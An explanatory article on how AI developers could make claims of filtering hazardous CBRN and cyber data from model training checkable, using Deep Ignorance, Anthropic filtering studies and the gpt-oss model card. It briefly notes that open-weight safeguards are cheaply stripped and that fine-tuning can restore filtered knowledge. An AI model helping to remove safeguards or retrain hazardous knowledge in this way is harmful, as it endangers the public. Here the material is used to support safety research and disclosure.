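# What a developer must publish to make a claim of hazardous-data filtering checkable

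## What does a claim to have filtered hazardous training data assert?

Hazardous-data filtering is the removal of dangerous material from a language model's training data before training. The material is usually text that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or break into computer systems. A model trained without this material should be worse at explaining how to do these things, even to a user who has bypassed its refusals. Several AI developers now say in the documents accompanying their models that they filter in this way, but readers of those documents usually have no way to find out what the filtering involved.

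This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. After release, the developer can't enforce safety controls on the model or recall it. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to strip the safeguards from the open-weight models they tested. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model looks like sturdier protection than training the model to refuse. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

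### How a document passes through a filter

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, it learns most of what it will know from a huge general collection of text, much of it web pages. Mid-training, which some researchers call annealing, is a shorter stage on selected data, with more technical and instructional text in the mix. In post-training, the last stage, the developer teaches the model to answer questions, use tools and refuse certain requests, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the developer wants.

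O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained the experimental models in *Deep Ignorance* on 500 billion tokens and then mid-trained them on 50 billion. A filter on the pretraining data does not cover the data used in later stages unless the developer applies it there too.

O'Brien and colleagues also published their filter, so readers can easily trace how it would handle a document such as a magazine article about bird flu on a poultry farm.

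The bird flu article first goes through a keyword check. The researchers had a language model draw up a list of terms from scientific papers on worrying areas of biology. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the work. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further review, as a little over nine in ten of the pretraining documents did. The article mentions pathogens and a few other listed words, so it goes on to a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier estimates the probability that the article contains the unwanted kind of knowledge, and documents that score above a threshold fixed in advance by the developer are removed. Suppose the article scores 0.2 (an invented number) and falls below the threshold.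 It then joins the retained set, the data on which the model will train. A laboratory paper on altering the same virus might score 0.9 and be removed.

Small changes to the filtering process change which documents are removed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their pretraining data with the keyword check alone, which would have removed the poultry article too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) chose a final filter that had no keyword check and used a classifier to score every document. They work with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They tried a range of thresholds and reported their main result at 0.939. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text, but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer using any of these filters could truthfully write that it had filtered its data.

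### The sentence in the gpt-oss model card

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. The pretraining section of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has one sentence on hazardous data. It says that, to improve the model's safety, OpenAI "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" and did so "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", an earlier OpenAI model. Later, the card says more weakly that OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN.

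OpenAI names a training stage, a subject and a particular set of filters, which is more than some developers offer. But the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), to which OpenAI refers, describes those filters in a single bullet point. According to it, OpenAI used its Moderation API (a service that flags harmful text) and some safety classifiers to remove several kinds of data, including child sexual abuse material and CBRN. The same card gives error figures for a classifier that checks the model's voice output. In English, 96% of the outputs it flagged were real deviations from the approved voice, and it caught all the deviations in the test. OpenAI was therefore able to report such figures, but it gave none for the CBRN filters.

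OpenAI does not say which topics or kinds of document it counted as hazardous, what the filters consisted of, or what score a document needed to be removed. It also does not say how many documents or tokens the filters removed, or give an estimate of how much hazardous text remained. GPT-4o's pretraining data ended in October 2023 and gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. A filter tuned on one collection can do worse on another, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone tested the filters again on the new data. The sentence covers only pretraining, so a reader cannot tell whether post-training data or text written by other models went through the same filters. OpenAI also does not describe a version of gpt-oss trained without the filters, which would give a baseline for measuring their effect.

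*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's companion paper, mentions that the company also cut several biology-related pretraining datasets to about half their size. Reducing biology data in general is different from removing the dangerous part, and someone who read only the pretraining section of the model card would not know that OpenAI had done both.

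### Four claims in one sentence

A reader can take a sentence like this to mean any of four things:

- the developer ran a filter;
- most of the hazardous material is gone from the training data;
- the model lacks the hazardous knowledge;
- the release is less dangerous.

Read literally, OpenAI asserts only that it ran a filter, and gives safety as the purpose. The rest is easy to supply without noticing.

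The claim that a filter ran is about what happened on the developer's computers, and code, settings and logs would establish it. A developer can make the claim true with little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The claim would also be true if the filter caught only ten documents in a billion.

To show that most of the hazardous material is gone, a developer needs to define that material and estimate how much of it remains. The estimate requires sampling the retained data and having subject experts read the samples. A high classifier score on a prepared test is not enough, as Chen and colleagues found. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. The best classifier on this test, a large model given written rules about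 CBRN content, scored 0.96, where 1 means no errors of either kind. They then added it as a second step to their filter and trained a model on the filtered data. That model did slightly better on questions about hazardous topics than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which seems plausible, though they did not test it.

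Finding out whether a model lacks the hazardous knowledge requires testing the model, because the same fact can appear in a paper that the filter removed, a textbook that it kept and a forum thread that no keyword matched. A capable model may also work out some of what it never read.

The filter that Chen and colleagues finally chose shows how wide the gap can be. They read samples of what it had flagged and found the CBRN content they were after. They then compared paired models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the reduction as a share of the score above chance is

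(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Two-thirds of the measurable knowledge remained after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, using different filters and models, brought scores on the biology part of the same test close to guessing. So filtering can remove the knowledge, but nobody can infer that it did just from the fact that a developer removed data.

A comparison of two OpenAI models gives a further reason for caution. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, whose biology data had been halved, with o4-mini, whose data had not undergone the same cut, after training both to stop refusing. The two models did about equally well on both general benchmarks and biology, so the researchers saw no substantial effect from the cut. The comparison shows how much data a developer can remove without a visible loss of knowledge, but it does not isolate the effect of the reused CBRN filters,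 which may have worked well or badly.

Even if the knowledge really is missing, the danger of releasing the model depends on what an attacker can do with it and other available resources. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 biology questions. When given a passage containing each answer, their filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A search tool could supply such passages, although the researchers note that an attacker who can search for the passage could also just read it, so the model may not be adding much. An attacker can also train the missing knowledge back in. The AI Security Institute studied filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn mainly from biological data, and found it effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training after release).

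A more basic difficulty is that information is only part of an attack. Guerra calls getting it out of a model "one small step" in a long process. The attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. If those steps are the main obstacle, a model could lose a good deal of knowledge while the overall risk barely changed. A knowledge test can't measure that change in risk, which requires studies of what people manage to do with the model and a decision about what to compare the released model with.

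OpenAI's argument about danger in the gpt-oss card hardly involves the filter. Its staff trained gpt-oss-120b further, as a well-funded attacker might, and concluded that even then the model stayed below the level OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry. They also found that, on most of the biology evaluations, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b. One can dispute these tests, but the case for release that OpenAI built on them would be just as strong if the GPT-4o filters had removed nothing.

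### What makes a claim checkable

A filtering claim is checkable when it is specific enough that a finding could refute it, and when an outsider can recompute it from published material, test it on the model, or compare it with other published figures.

Some claims are too vague to check. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card refers to "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". It is hard to think of a discovery that would contradict this.

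The gpt-oss sentence is better because it would be false if OpenAI had used new filters, or none. But an outsider can't check it, because OpenAI has published neither the filters nor the data, and the GPT-4o card has no figures to compare with the claim. The weights are public, so anyone can test the model on virology, but no score would count against the claim because OpenAI never said which questions gpt-oss should be unable to answer.

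O'Brien and colleagues state that their keyword check removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. They released the data, the filtering code and the models, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the count or test the filtered and unfiltered models side by side. EleutherAI says it could be relatively open because the filter targeted a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A company filtering for knowledge that is actually dangerous could not publish everything. Even a checkable claim may be trivial, since the 8.42% figure alone is compatible with a filter that removed the wrong documents.

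Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, thinks large AI developers choose to withhold details. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, a newsletter for Fortune, Goldman (2025) quotes her as saying that they "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything." She attributes this to competition and fear of copyright claims, and rejects the idea that training datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. Her own laboratory works in the open, and her criticism is a little too sweeping. Five days after the newsletter appeared, Chen and colleagues published a method, a threshold and a comparison of paired models, although for an experiment and not for a named Claude product. Her criticism is more accurate for the statements developers publish with their models. *Deep Ignorance* reviews several and finds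 none with precise details of what the developer filtered, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

To make a claim like OpenAI's checkable, a developer would have to report its hazard criteria, the share of data it removed, and estimates of what the filter missed and what it removed by mistake. It would also have to report tests of the model with and without filtering, the effort needed to restore the removed knowledge, and how it treated the later training stages and any synthetic data (text that a model wrote) or distilled data (outputs of one model used to train another).

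## How should a developer define what counts as hazardous?

O'Brien and colleagues published a few of the documents that their filters removed. One was a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. Removing it was a mistake under any reasonable definition of "hazardous". Another was the abstract of a paper that compared small RNA molecules in the blood cells of hepatitis B patients and healthy people. Whether removing the abstract was a mistake depends on the hazard criteria, the written rules for what counts as hazardous.

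The figures a developer might publish about its filter also depend on how it defines "hazardous". One such figure is recall, the fraction of hazardous documents that the filter removed. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents with laboratory protocols for making viruses more dangerous, and 9,000 that discuss dangerous viruses at an expert level without giving protocols. A filter removes 5,000 documents: 950 of the protocols, 2,000 of the expert discussions and 2,050 about other things. If only protocols count as hazardous, recall is 950 / 1,000 = 95%. Counting expert discussion as well lowers recall to 2,950 / 10,000 = 29.5%, but raises precision, the fraction of removed documents that were hazardous, from 19% to 59%.

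With the same filter and the same data, a developer could report a better number by choosing the definition after seeing the results. This is a good reason to write and date the criteria before running the filter.

### What to write down

A developer should base its criteria for hazardous data on a description of the threat. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) described the threats they had in mind before writing the questions for their test of weapons-related knowledge. In biology, they worried mainly about agents that could start a pandemic, and they set out the steps an attacker would take, from the first idea through designing, building and testing the agent to releasing it.

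A definition of hazardous data should also say who the developer fears might misuse the data, because that determines what the filter should look for. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers built for Anthropic that screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. They were designed with an untrained person in mind, who can't tell a correct instruction from a wrong one and so needs a source that is detailed and nearly always right. A step-by-step explanation of how to keep cells alive in a dish helps such a person but is useless to a virologist, while a terse paper on an unusual mutation might help only the virologist.

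The developer's list of topics should include those it chose not to filter. Sharma and colleagues found that specifying harmless categories made their classifiers noticeably better. The Chinese developer Moonshot uses the label "cyber-related", which on its own could cover a firewall manual.

Dual-use text, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, needs its own rule. Li and colleagues mostly chose offensive knowledge for their test and left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures. They warn that in cybersecurity, removing dual-use knowledge from a model may hurt defenders as much as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label some of their documents, and told it to mark borderline text as hazardous and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID-19. They also scored long documents in pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece scored too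 high. Both choices could change the labels of many documents and are easy to state.

A reader also needs to know who applied the rules. Some of O'Brien and colleagues' labels came from experts who selected scientific papers, and about 75,000 came from the language model. If people label the documents, the developer should state their field, the instructions they received and how often they agreed when they judged the same documents independently.

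Raw agreement can flatter. Suppose two virologists each label the same 1,000 documents, each marks 50 as hazardous, and they agree on 940 of the 1,000. That sounds excellent. But nearly all the agreement is about documents that are obviously harmless, and two people marking 5% at random would already agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

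(0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this case, the virologists marked 80 documents between them, but both marked only 20 of those. Recall measured against one virologist's labels could therefore be quite different from recall measured against the other's. An outsider would probably learn more from a few of the documents they disagreed on, published with the final ruling and the reason for it, than from another page of definitions.

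The criteria should specify languages and file types, because an otherwise sound rule may not cover all the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect that translation exercises confused it. Their expert-selected examples were almost all scientific papers, so they had a model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles to prepare the classifier for the rest of the web. Readers should be able to find out whether anyone wrote or tested a multilingual model's filtering rules for Chinese or Russian, or for computer code and tables.

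Criteria need a version number and a date. Chen and colleagues tried two versions of their written rules. They said the second "focused on a different aspect of CBRN", but did not say which.

### Four ways to draw the line

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their line from the biology part of WMDP, which covers six topics:

- dual-use virology;
- bioweapons and bioterrorism;
- reverse genetics, the technique of rebuilding a virus from copies of its genes;
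- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning research that makes existing pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease;
- viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells;
- "expanding access", which includes ways around the controls on buying dangerous material.

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into red (actual weapon recipes), yellow (expert material close to it) and green (general biology). They wrote questions only about yellow, because publishing questions about red would help attackers, so these topics leave out the most dangerous knowledge. A filter built on them therefore removes material close to the hazardous knowledge, in the hope of removing the hazardous knowledge too.

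In practice, examples determined what counted as hazardous more than the list did. The WMDP team collected 24,453 papers on the worrying topics, including those it drew its questions from, and 66,360 on general biology, then trained the classifier to tell the two sets apart. "Hazardous" therefore means roughly "like the papers in the first set". That is a workable definition, and researchers can apply for access to that set. But the filter and the test of its success both come from WMDP, so a low score shows that the filter fits WMDP's definition of hazard, not that the definition is right.

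Anthropic's researchers started from written rules, which they call a constitution. Chen and colleagues did not print theirs, which covers CBRN weapons, but they point to an example in *Constitutional Classifiers*. That example covers only chemical weapons and was written for screening conversations. It uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals. Text is harmful if it covers acquiring, producing, preparing for use or weaponizing a Schedule 1 chemical. Text about evading purchase controls on Schedule 2 chemicals also counts. A long companion list names harmless subjects, from the chemistry of baking to "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

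Half of this rule can be applied by looking up the answer, which makes it unusually easy to argue about. The rule is still hard to apply to borderline cases. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam and 26% of those in a much harder one. They think larger classifiers would narrow the gap, since these did better in their tests.

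Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why their rule-based classifier was a disappointing filter: synthetic documents differ from real ones, and harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. If harm is that nuanced, a developer who published a constitution without labelled examples would leave out much of the definition the filter used. Even for this rule-based classifier, part of the working definition came from WMDP, because the synthetic "harmful" documents were a model's answers to WMDP questions.

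Developers of biological models have mostly defined hazardous data by organism. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Databases already record which organism a sequence came from, so an outsider with the data could repeat the exclusion almost mechanically, without a panel of experts.

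Type of organism is an imprecise way to define a hazard. Evo 2's rule removes viruses that infect only plants but does not cover dangerous bacteria. Even for viruses alone, the definition can be broad or narrow. Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested sets of proteins: all viral proteins plus close relatives found in other organisms, all viral proteins, those from viruses that infect eukaryotes, those from viruses that infect humans, those from viral pathogens of concern, and those from influenza A alone. A developer could remove any of these sets and say that it had filtered out dangerous viral data.

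A broad rule also may not reduce the danger people have in mind. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their largest model could rank mutations by effect when its training data contained no viral proteins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, filtering lowered the model's score by 0.34 on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 on the family that includes influenza. These averages come from only six and nine experiments, respectively, and the unfiltered models had learned retroviruses best, so their scores there had further to fall. Still, someone who took "we removed all viruses" to mean that the model had become much less capable with pandemic flu would have been wrong.

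For ordinary text, the nearest equivalent is a list of names. Chen and colleagues used one to score documents by how densely they mentioned worrying CBRN terms, and found that adding this score to their classifier did not consistently help.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI system could learn from it. This is the most developed alternative to a single cutoff. *Science* also published a version of the proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

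| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the levels below | Most biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome sequences, protein structures |
| BDL-2 | Host range, crossover to humans, survival outside a host and evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Measurements of binding to different species' tissues |
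| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for families likely to infect humans | Transmission rates linked to variants |
| BDL-4 | How variants exceed known natural strains in these respects, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Sequences annotated with such effects |

Most data would stay open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the restricted share at an estimated 1%. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for governing some biological data. But Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers support data controls, and they present the levels as their own first attempt.

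The levels were designed to control access to new laboratory data, not to filter web text, but a developer could still borrow the idea and report separately on mild and severe material. The scheme is based on a guess that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous for a model to learn from than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if such predictions proved to work well in general.

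They also define the levels less precisely than they would like. They criticise American research rules that make scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because such vague standards leave too much to local judgement. But their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to enable some ability. They know the work is unfinished, and want an independent board to turn the levels into objective rules naming virus families, data types and quantities, with appeals and regular revision.

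What counts as hazardous can also change during an outbreak. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), examines how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant ongoing outbreak. The same file could then be restricted one month and open the next, so a developer using such a rule would have to state the date on which it applied the rule.

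### A vaccine review under two rules

A review article about making influenza vaccines in cell cultures might explain how manufacturers choose a strain, prepare a seed virus that grows well, grow it, inactivate it and test the batches. One section might describe using reverse genetics to prepare the seed virus.

A rule like O'Brien and colleagues' would count the review as hazardous. Under their rule, a document is hazardous if it matches any single criterion, even if it is a borderline case. They withheld the detailed criteria they gave the labelling model, so the six topics have to stand in for them, and reverse genetics is one of the six. The review might even be removed before it reached a classifier. "Inactivated vaccine" is among the 100 keywords they published as a random sample of their list, and where they filtered by keyword alone, one more listed term would be enough to remove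 the review.

Under a rule built like the chemical weapons constitution, text is hazardous only if it concerns an agent on a named list and explains how to acquire, produce, prepare or deliver it. A second list marks vaccine manufacture as harmless. If the first list includes a few exceptionally dangerous influenza strains but no seasonal ones, a review of seasonal vaccines counts as harmless and stays in the training data.

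If the filter removes this review, the developer would report a success under the first rule and an error under the second. The second rule can also be ambiguous. If the review added a chapter on a vaccine against one of the listed strains, it would match both lists, because it explains how to produce a listed agent and is about vaccine manufacture. Unless the developer has written down which list takes precedence, two careful labellers could follow the rules exactly and disagree.

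### Is any line arbitrary?

Cases like this invite the objection that no principled line exists, and that detailed criteria only make arbitrary choices look scientific. People who build filters partly agree. O'Brien and colleagues say that attempts to define acceptable behaviour precisely usually leave grey areas that people can exploit, and add, "We do not confront this challenge here." Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far a developer can target harmful information without also removing useful information.

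The boundary of what counts as hazardous can be partly a matter of convention and still have clear cases on either side. The basketball page, for example, is clearly not hazardous. Nobody will discover the exact point at which virology becomes weapons research, but governments also had to negotiate the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they have worked with them for decades.

Publishing a definition also lets people dispute it. Li and colleagues put viral vectors on their list while acknowledging their value for gene therapy, because they judged that wide public access to the information would bring little benefit and could do harm. A gene therapist who thinks this is badly wrong can quote the sentence and say why. The same gene therapist cannot tell whether OpenAI's filters for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" removed this research, and so cannot know whether there is anything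 to object to.

A definition of hazardous data can be open to dispute and still be wrong. A developer could, for example, publish a clear rule that it chose because it was easy to satisfy. Some details, perhaps including keyword lists, may also be unsafe to publish.

A developer can measure how much the objection matters in a given case by having independent experts apply the criteria. If they mostly agree, the grey area is acceptably small. If they don't, a single recall figure is misleading, and the developer should give one figure for a narrow definition and another for a broad one, much as Maiwald and colleagues did with their nested sets of viruses. A reader who thinks viral vectors are harmless could then use the figure that leaves them out.

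## What does the share of data removed show?

The removal share, the fraction of the training data that the filter took out, is probably the easiest figure for a developer to report. The filtering program can count documents as it deletes them, so nobody has to read them. But "we removed 2%" alone could describe very different filters, depending on what the developer counted and what total it divided by.

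### Documents or tokens

Suppose a filter removes 2% of documents, and these are scientific papers five times as long as the rest. If an ordinary document is one unit long, then out of every 100 documents the filter removes 2 × 5 = 10 units of text and keeps 98. The share of tokens removed is

10 / (10 + 98) ≈ 9.3%.

If the removed documents were a fifth as long as the rest, removing 2% of documents would remove only 0.4% of tokens. A developer that knew both figures could truthfully quote 9.3% of tokens to people worried about bioweapons and 2% of documents to people worried about losing good biology.

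Real filters can produce much wider gaps. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that selects web text for quality, not safety, and lists the documents and tokens that each filter removed. The filter for documents with too few words removed 9,027,536 documents containing 469 million tokens. The filter for documents with too many words removed only 5,969 documents, but they contained 1.77 billion tokens, nearly four times as many.

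Readers can't convert between a share of documents and a share of tokens unless they know how long the removed documents were. O'Brien and colleagues report their removal shares in documents. Most of what they removed from their mid-training data came from web pages, which averaged about 1,220 tokens, and from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, whose entries averaged about 370. One of their filters removed 4.96% of mid-training documents. That would be 3.3% of the tokens if the removed documents were all average Semantic Scholar entries, and 10.8% if they were all average web pages.

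So a developer should report both units. It should also name its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because different tokenizers give different counts for the same text.

### A share of what?

The pipeline in *FLUX* started with 425 billion tokens of web text, and a step that identifies each document's language removed 81% of them. If a hazard filter added after that step removed 1 billion tokens, that would be 0.24% of the original text, or 1.2% of the text that reached the filter. The second figure is more useful, and the developer should report it separately from other kinds of cleaning. Otherwise, the developer could truthfully say that its "quality and safety filters" removed over 80% of its raw data even if the safety filter removed nothing.

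The denominator of a percentage is easy to lose track of. The same table lists 16,752,457 tokens removed by a blocklist of web domains and gives this as 0.26% of the total. It would be 0.004% of 425 billion tokens. The printed percentage, like those in several neighbouring rows, fits a total of about 6.4 billion. This discrepancy doesn't matter much for a quality filter, but readers can notice it only because the table gives raw counts beside the percentages. Disclosures about hazard filtering should include raw counts for the same reason.

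Deduplication also changes the share. Web collections contain many copies of the same pages, and developers often delete the extra copies before training. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents and the filter flags 10,000 of them, or 1%. If every flagged document is unique but every harmless page appears four times, deduplication leaves 10,000 flagged documents and 247,500 harmless ones. The share rises to 3.9%, though the filter flags the same documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that they used a deduplicated collection of 409,935,485 documents for pretraining.

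Developers should also break down the overall share by training stage, source and language. O'Brien and colleagues compared two of their filters on each source of mid-training data. The filters mostly agreed about web pages and academic papers but disagreed a great deal about StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. When the researchers checked a sample of the removed StackExchange posts, most seemed to have been removed by mistake. One was a programmer's question about how to protect compiled software from reverse engineering. StackExchange supplied only about 2.5 million of the 89 million mid-training documents, so nobody would have found this problem from the total.

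A breakdown by language can show where the filter doesn't work. If a developer removed 3% of its English text and 0.01% of its Russian text, the most likely explanation is that the filter can't process Russian.

### The *Deep Ignorance* figures

O'Brien and colleagues report shares for each training stage and for several versions of their filter. Their keyword check passed 91.58% of pretraining documents and 90.64% of mid-training documents without further review. The versions handled the remaining documents differently.

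| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Mid-training documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check alone in both stages ("strong") | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Keyword check alone in pretraining, keyword check and classifier in mid-training ("weak") | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Keyword check and classifier in both stages, with a higher threshold ("extra weak") | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The 8.42% that the strong filter removed is about 34.5 million documents. In mid-training, the keyword check flagged 9.36% of the data, but the classifier confirmed only about half of that, so the two-step filter removed 4.96%.

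The threshold also made a large difference. The weak filter removed anything that scored above 0.0105. The researchers chose this very low threshold after seeing that it removed about 5% of the mid-training data. They wanted to err on the side of removing too much. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cut the share removed to 2.02%. The article about bird flu on a poultry farm, with its invented score of 0.2, would have been removed at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

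Reporting the steps separately also shows how the datasets differ. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed about 11% of the documents that the keyword check had flagged in the pretraining data, and about 22% of those flagged in the mid-training data. The mid-training data contained far more science, so a document full of virology terms was more likely to be classified as hazardous.

Chen and colleagues report a threshold of 0.939 but not the share of data removed. This threshold can't be compared with 0.0105 to judge which filter was more lenient, because the two groups trained different classifiers on different examples, and there is no reason to think that a score of 0.9 means the same thing in both. Without running the classifier, a reader can't tell whether a threshold of 0.939 removed 0.1% of the data or 10%.

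### Filters that remove single tokens

All of this assumes that a filter keeps or removes whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They wanted small models to be ignorant of medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained a classifier to judge each token in its context. They then applied either loss masking or removal to the flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves a flagged token in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

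A developer using this method should report the share of tokens that it flagged and whether the model could still read them. A count of documents wouldn't help a reader much, because the developer could say either that it removed none or that it filtered most of them, since only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's data contained no medical tokens. The developer should also describe how the flagged tokens were spread across documents, because a filter that takes a few words from every document is different from one that empties a few documents. In this dataset, medical tokens made up more than a tenth of the text in 37% of documents.

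The stated size of the training set needs the same care. If a developer masks 20% of a 500-billion-token dataset, its model processes all 500 billion tokens but learns to predict only 400 billion of them.

Rathi and Radford also built a document classifier for comparison, and it flagged 18% of documents as medical. According to their token labels, only about half of the text in those documents was medical, though the exact fraction is uncertain because the labels came from an automatic method that they admit is noisy. Even a filter that flags only the right documents will remove a good deal of harmless text along with the hazardous text. The share of tokens removed counts both, so it overstates how much hazardous text was removed.

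### What fills the gap

A developer that removes data has less to train on. To keep the training run the same length, it has to repeat some of the retained data or add other data.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, to match the number of tokens used to train the unfiltered model. If the removed documents were of average length, replacing 8.42% of the pretraining data meant training on about 9% of the retained set twice. Chen and colleagues drew from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. If an example is a whole document, the two datasets can still contain different amounts of text, because documents vary in length.

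The content of the replacement data matters as well as the amount. If pages about sport and cooking replace the ordinary biology that a virology filter also removes, the model will be worse at biology in general, and a poor score on hazardous questions may partly reflect that. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues replaced what their two-step filter removed from mid-training with documents that the keyword check had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same. The resulting model scored 44.8% on a broad exam, close to the unfiltered model's 44.9%, while the model with keyword filtering alone scored 43.2%. This is consistent with replacement helping, but the keyword filter also removed more documents, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

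Choosing replacements this way can repeat hazardous text that the classifier missed. Any such text will be among the borderline documents, which the keyword check flagged and the classifier cleared. These made up 9.36 − 4.96 = 4.40% of the mid-training documents. If the replacements for the removed 4.96% all came from that group, each document in it would appear a little more than twice on average, including any that the classifier wrongly cleared.

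A developer should therefore state where the replacement text came from, how often any of it was repeated, and whether it passed the same filter as the rest of the data.

### Why the size of the share proves little

Rathi and Radford found strong evidence that removing a large share of data does not by itself mean the filtering is good. They took six classifiers of varying accuracy and set each one's threshold so that it flagged exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters, because the models lost more medical knowledge for a given loss elsewhere.

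Some developers choose in advance what share of the data to remove. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medicine as a stand-in, removed the documents that its classifier ranked as most medical until 20% of all tokens were gone. A share chosen this way doesn't show how well the classifier worked, because one that scored documents at random would also have reached 20%.

When a filter removes a large share of the data, most of what it removes may be harmless. O'Brien and colleagues think their filters probably had high false-positive rates, but they did not measure the filters' accuracy on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. One of the removed documents they published is a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19. Removing more documents did not clearly help either, since the models trained with 9.36% and 4.96%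 of mid-training documents removed scored similarly on questions about hazardous biology.

A small share isn't a bad sign in itself, since truly dangerous text may be very rare, but a filter that removes little and is usually right can still miss a lot of it. Glarou and Jaggi also measured what happened when they took only the top 5% of tokens, a set they used for a separate part of their training method. On labelled test documents, 94% of those above this cutoff were medical, but they made up only 51% of all the medical documents. Calculating recall from the share removed also requires estimates of how common the hazardous material was before filtering and how much of the removed data was hazardous.

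### Trivial filters and changes between versions

The removal share is still worth demanding, because it can show that something is wrong even though it can't show that everything is right.

If a filter caught only ten documents in a billion, the share removed would immediately show that it did almost nothing. Less extreme shares need to be compared with those of other filters. Suppose a developer trains on English web text, says it targets roughly the same topics as O'Brien and colleagues, and reports removing 0.001% of documents. Their most lenient filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, over 900 times as much. The developer would have to explain the difference, and may have a good reason for it, such as a much narrower definition of what is hazardous.

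The share can also reveal changes from one model to the next. When OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss, it could have published the removal share for both models. If the share had fallen from, say, 2% to 0.2%, readers would have known that either the data contained less hazardous material or the filters were missing more of it. To find out which, the developer could ask experts to read a sample of the newer documents that passed the filters.

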